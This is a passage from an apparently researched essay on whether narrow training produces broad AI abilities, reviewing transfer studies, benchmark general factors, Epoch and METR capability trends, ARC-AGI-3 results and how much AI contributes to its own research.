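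Training on other subjects seems to help much less with puzzles. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training on puzzles raised accuracy on a puzzle test to about 30 per cent, while training on other subjects brought little or no improvement. The paper suggests that puzzles are rare in pretraining. The two studies used different models and puzzles, but together they fit the idea that narrow training helps most where a model already has knowledge to draw on.

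### A strategy that did not transfer

A model can also learn a good method and then fail to use it. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a function and an output and asked for two inputs that would produce that output. For example, if a function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, both 3 and 8 produce the output 3. The researchers trained the model on 18 functions and tested it on six others.

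On new functions of the same general kind, the model got about 90 per cent right. It usually worked backwards from the output one step at a time. When the researchers asked for three to six inputs instead of two, it still got more than 80 per cent right. But on functions whose outputs were longer or shorter than their inputs, accuracy fell to 6 per cent. The model often stopped working backwards and kept guessing whole strings until it reached its length limit.

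Pang and Wang added functions for which every output has exactly one possible input to the training tasks, although these were less like the hard tests and not clearly more difficult than the original tasks. The model then worked backwards almost twice as often on the hard tests and did much better on them, while its accuracy on familiar problems stayed about the same. Two models can therefore perform equally well on tasks like those in their training but very differently on other tasks. Similarly, an ape that had learned to crack nuts by understanding the problem might look no cleverer than one that had learned a fixed routine.

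### What pretraining had already supplied

These experiments are a weaker test of the argument from evolution than they first appear, because the models had already been exposed to mathematics in pretraining before they were trained on games. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that later training might make a model use an existing ability more reliably, or might create an ability that was previously out of reach. Only creating new abilities would show that narrow training can produce broad ones.

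Researchers often try to tell them apart by giving the original model many attempts. Suppose it solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts is:

1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 92%

If a model occasionally solves a problem and training raises its success rate to 50 per cent, a test that allows one attempt will show a large gain, but a test that allows 128 will show almost none. In that case, training has mostly made an existing ability more reliable. If the original model fails all 128 attempts and the trained one succeeds, training is more likely to have created a new ability. This isn't conclusive, because a model that succeeds once in a million attempts would nearly always fail all 128.

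Reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to do, or only help it succeed in fewer attempts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that it extends what a model can do in 128 attempts only if pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were just beyond the model's existing ability. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares two starting models. The first had learned the component skills of a task separately. Reinforcement learning taught it to combine them, and the starting model could not match the trained version's performance even with 512 attempts. The second had memorised complete solutions, and with 32 attempts it nearly matched its trained version.

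The starting model therefore matters as much as the training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models at early stages of pretraining, and found that a model's success over repeated attempts before this training helped predict whether it would benefit. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities may depend on what the model could already do.

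An advocate of the argument from evolution could reply that humans had a head start too. Hominins inherited ape brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection, and perhaps toolmaking and rivalry only drew out abilities those brains nearly had. The comparison is fair in some ways, since Cosmides and Tooby also explain human improvisation as the combining of existing skills. But no ape had ever encountered algebra, whereas a language model has trained on a great deal of it. When a model gets better at algebra after playing poker, some of the improvement comes from algebra that people had already written down.

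Pretraining might count as narrow because predicting text is a single task, but the text covers nearly everything people have written about, and predicting it well requires some grasp of those subjects. Models trained mainly on this task can translate, write programs and explain jokes. This is strong evidence that one simple objective can produce a wide range of abilities when the material is varied. It is much weaker evidence about training on narrow material. Training agents on hide-and-seek, the best example in this section of narrow training from scratch, produced little transfer.

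### A common factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one test generally do well on others, as we would expect if training mostly improved one general ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed the scores of 19 models on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. A single component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, far more than is usual in people. Ilić and Gignac found a weaker general factor in a study of 591 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that this factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation.

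As with human g, such a factor need not reflect a general ability. In a group of children aged 4 to 14, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Newer AI models likewise tend to be better at everything, since developers have improved their training in mathematics, coding and science together. Krakauer warns that this inflates the correlations, as do overlapping training data and developers' efforts to raise scores on well-known benchmarks.

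Comparing models from the same period reduces the effect of their age. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the leading component explained 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four released from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that models built for long reasoning have become more specialised. He may be right, but four models are too few to establish this. Scores on older tests were also nearing the maximum, which leaves little variation to analyse.

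The factor also reflects only differences between models, so a weakness they all shared would not appear in it. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, confirmed a general factor across 156 models and then looked for such weaknesses with three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to reopen boxes needlessly.

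The best models matched or beat people when the tests were in text, but did worse with pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on a picture version of the box test and 0.99 when the researchers added a written description that contained no new information. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version, and its results varied widely over three identical runs. People scored 0.96 on the easy version and 0.88 on the hard one, even without the record of past moves that the models received. Only 11 people took part, and the leading models have improved since, but few people who did so well with text would have had so much trouble with the pictures.

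### Steady progress and sudden jumps

A forecaster could stop believing that narrow training produces broad abilities and still expect abrupt progress. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8 on this index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's newest flagship model a score of 167.

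Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. At that rate, the index should have risen by about 16 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and it rose by 17. By AI Impacts' measure of jumps, GPT-6 Astra was less than two months ahead of the trend. Progress since the speed-up has therefore been rapid but steady, with no sign of a jump. However, the scale has no natural unit, so another 15 points might affect the world much more than the last 15 did.

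METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret, called the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. It found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days since 2019. The faster rate amounts to about 17-fold growth in a year, and the slower rate to less than fourfold.

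METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered some recent figures by up to 20 per cent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months, which would mean eightfold growth in a year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It has published no figure for GPT-6 Astra, so the time horizons can't show whether progress jumped in the second half of 2026.

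A steeply rising horizon also doesn't require an equally steep rise in ability. Suppose that a model has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task:

time horizon in minutes ≈ 0.69 ÷ chance of a fatal mistake per minute

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of failing in each minute of a task, its 50 per cent time horizon is 69 minutes, and if the chance is 0.1 per cent, the horizon is 11 and a half hours. If the chance fell steadily towards zero, the horizon would grow without limit, even with no sudden change in the model. Real tasks are less regular, and most of METR's come from software and related technical work, so the horizon may be much shorter for jobs with unclear goals or many people involved.

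Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark have risen in something much more like a jump. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best score was about 0.5 per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 63 per cent in September. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day. The higher score came from connecting the model to the puzzles with software that used features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model kept in its context.

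Solving an unfamiliar puzzle is close to the general ability that the argument from evolution is about, so a gain on such puzzles is better evidence of breadth than another gain in mathematics. It is weaker evidence of sudden progress, because gradual gains can look like a leap, as in the ten-step task earlier, and developers could practise on similar puzzles once the format was public. The Epoch index, which covers many more tasks, rose at close to its usual pace over the same period.

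No company has pulled far ahead of the others either, as one might have if it had found a decisive missing component. In *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score. So far this is closer to Christiano's expectation than to Yudkowsky's. But Yudkowsky's threshold could still lie ahead, and steady progress up to now is only limited evidence against it.

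### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

How abruptly AI takes off may depend less on past trends than on how much AI contributes to AI research. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates, and it has an interest in them looking capable.

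OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to study. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours.

An independent test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that writing the code was not the hardest part.

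A simple calculation shows why AI could do a large share of the work without yet speeding it up very much. Suppose that AI does its share instantly, while people do the rest as slowly as before:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − AI's share of the work)

Research is about 1.35 times as fast when AI's share is 26 per cent, twice as fast at 50 per cent and ten times as fast at 90 per cent. If the share rose steadily, the gains would therefore be modest at first and very large later. The time between could be years or only months, depending on how quickly the share rose. The formula leaves out some benefits, such as experiments that people would never have had time to run, and some delays that faster researchers can't avoid, such as waiting for large training runs to finish.

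The Epoch index does not yet clearly show such an effect. It has risen at about the same rate since 2024, while AI's role in research has grown enormously. AI may be contributing little, or it may be contributing a lot but only offsetting the growing difficulty of the problems. Spending on computing power has also risen, so even a faster rise in the index would be hard to attribute to AI's research work. Companies could provide better evidence by measuring how long the same research projects take with and without AI, and letting outsiders check the results.
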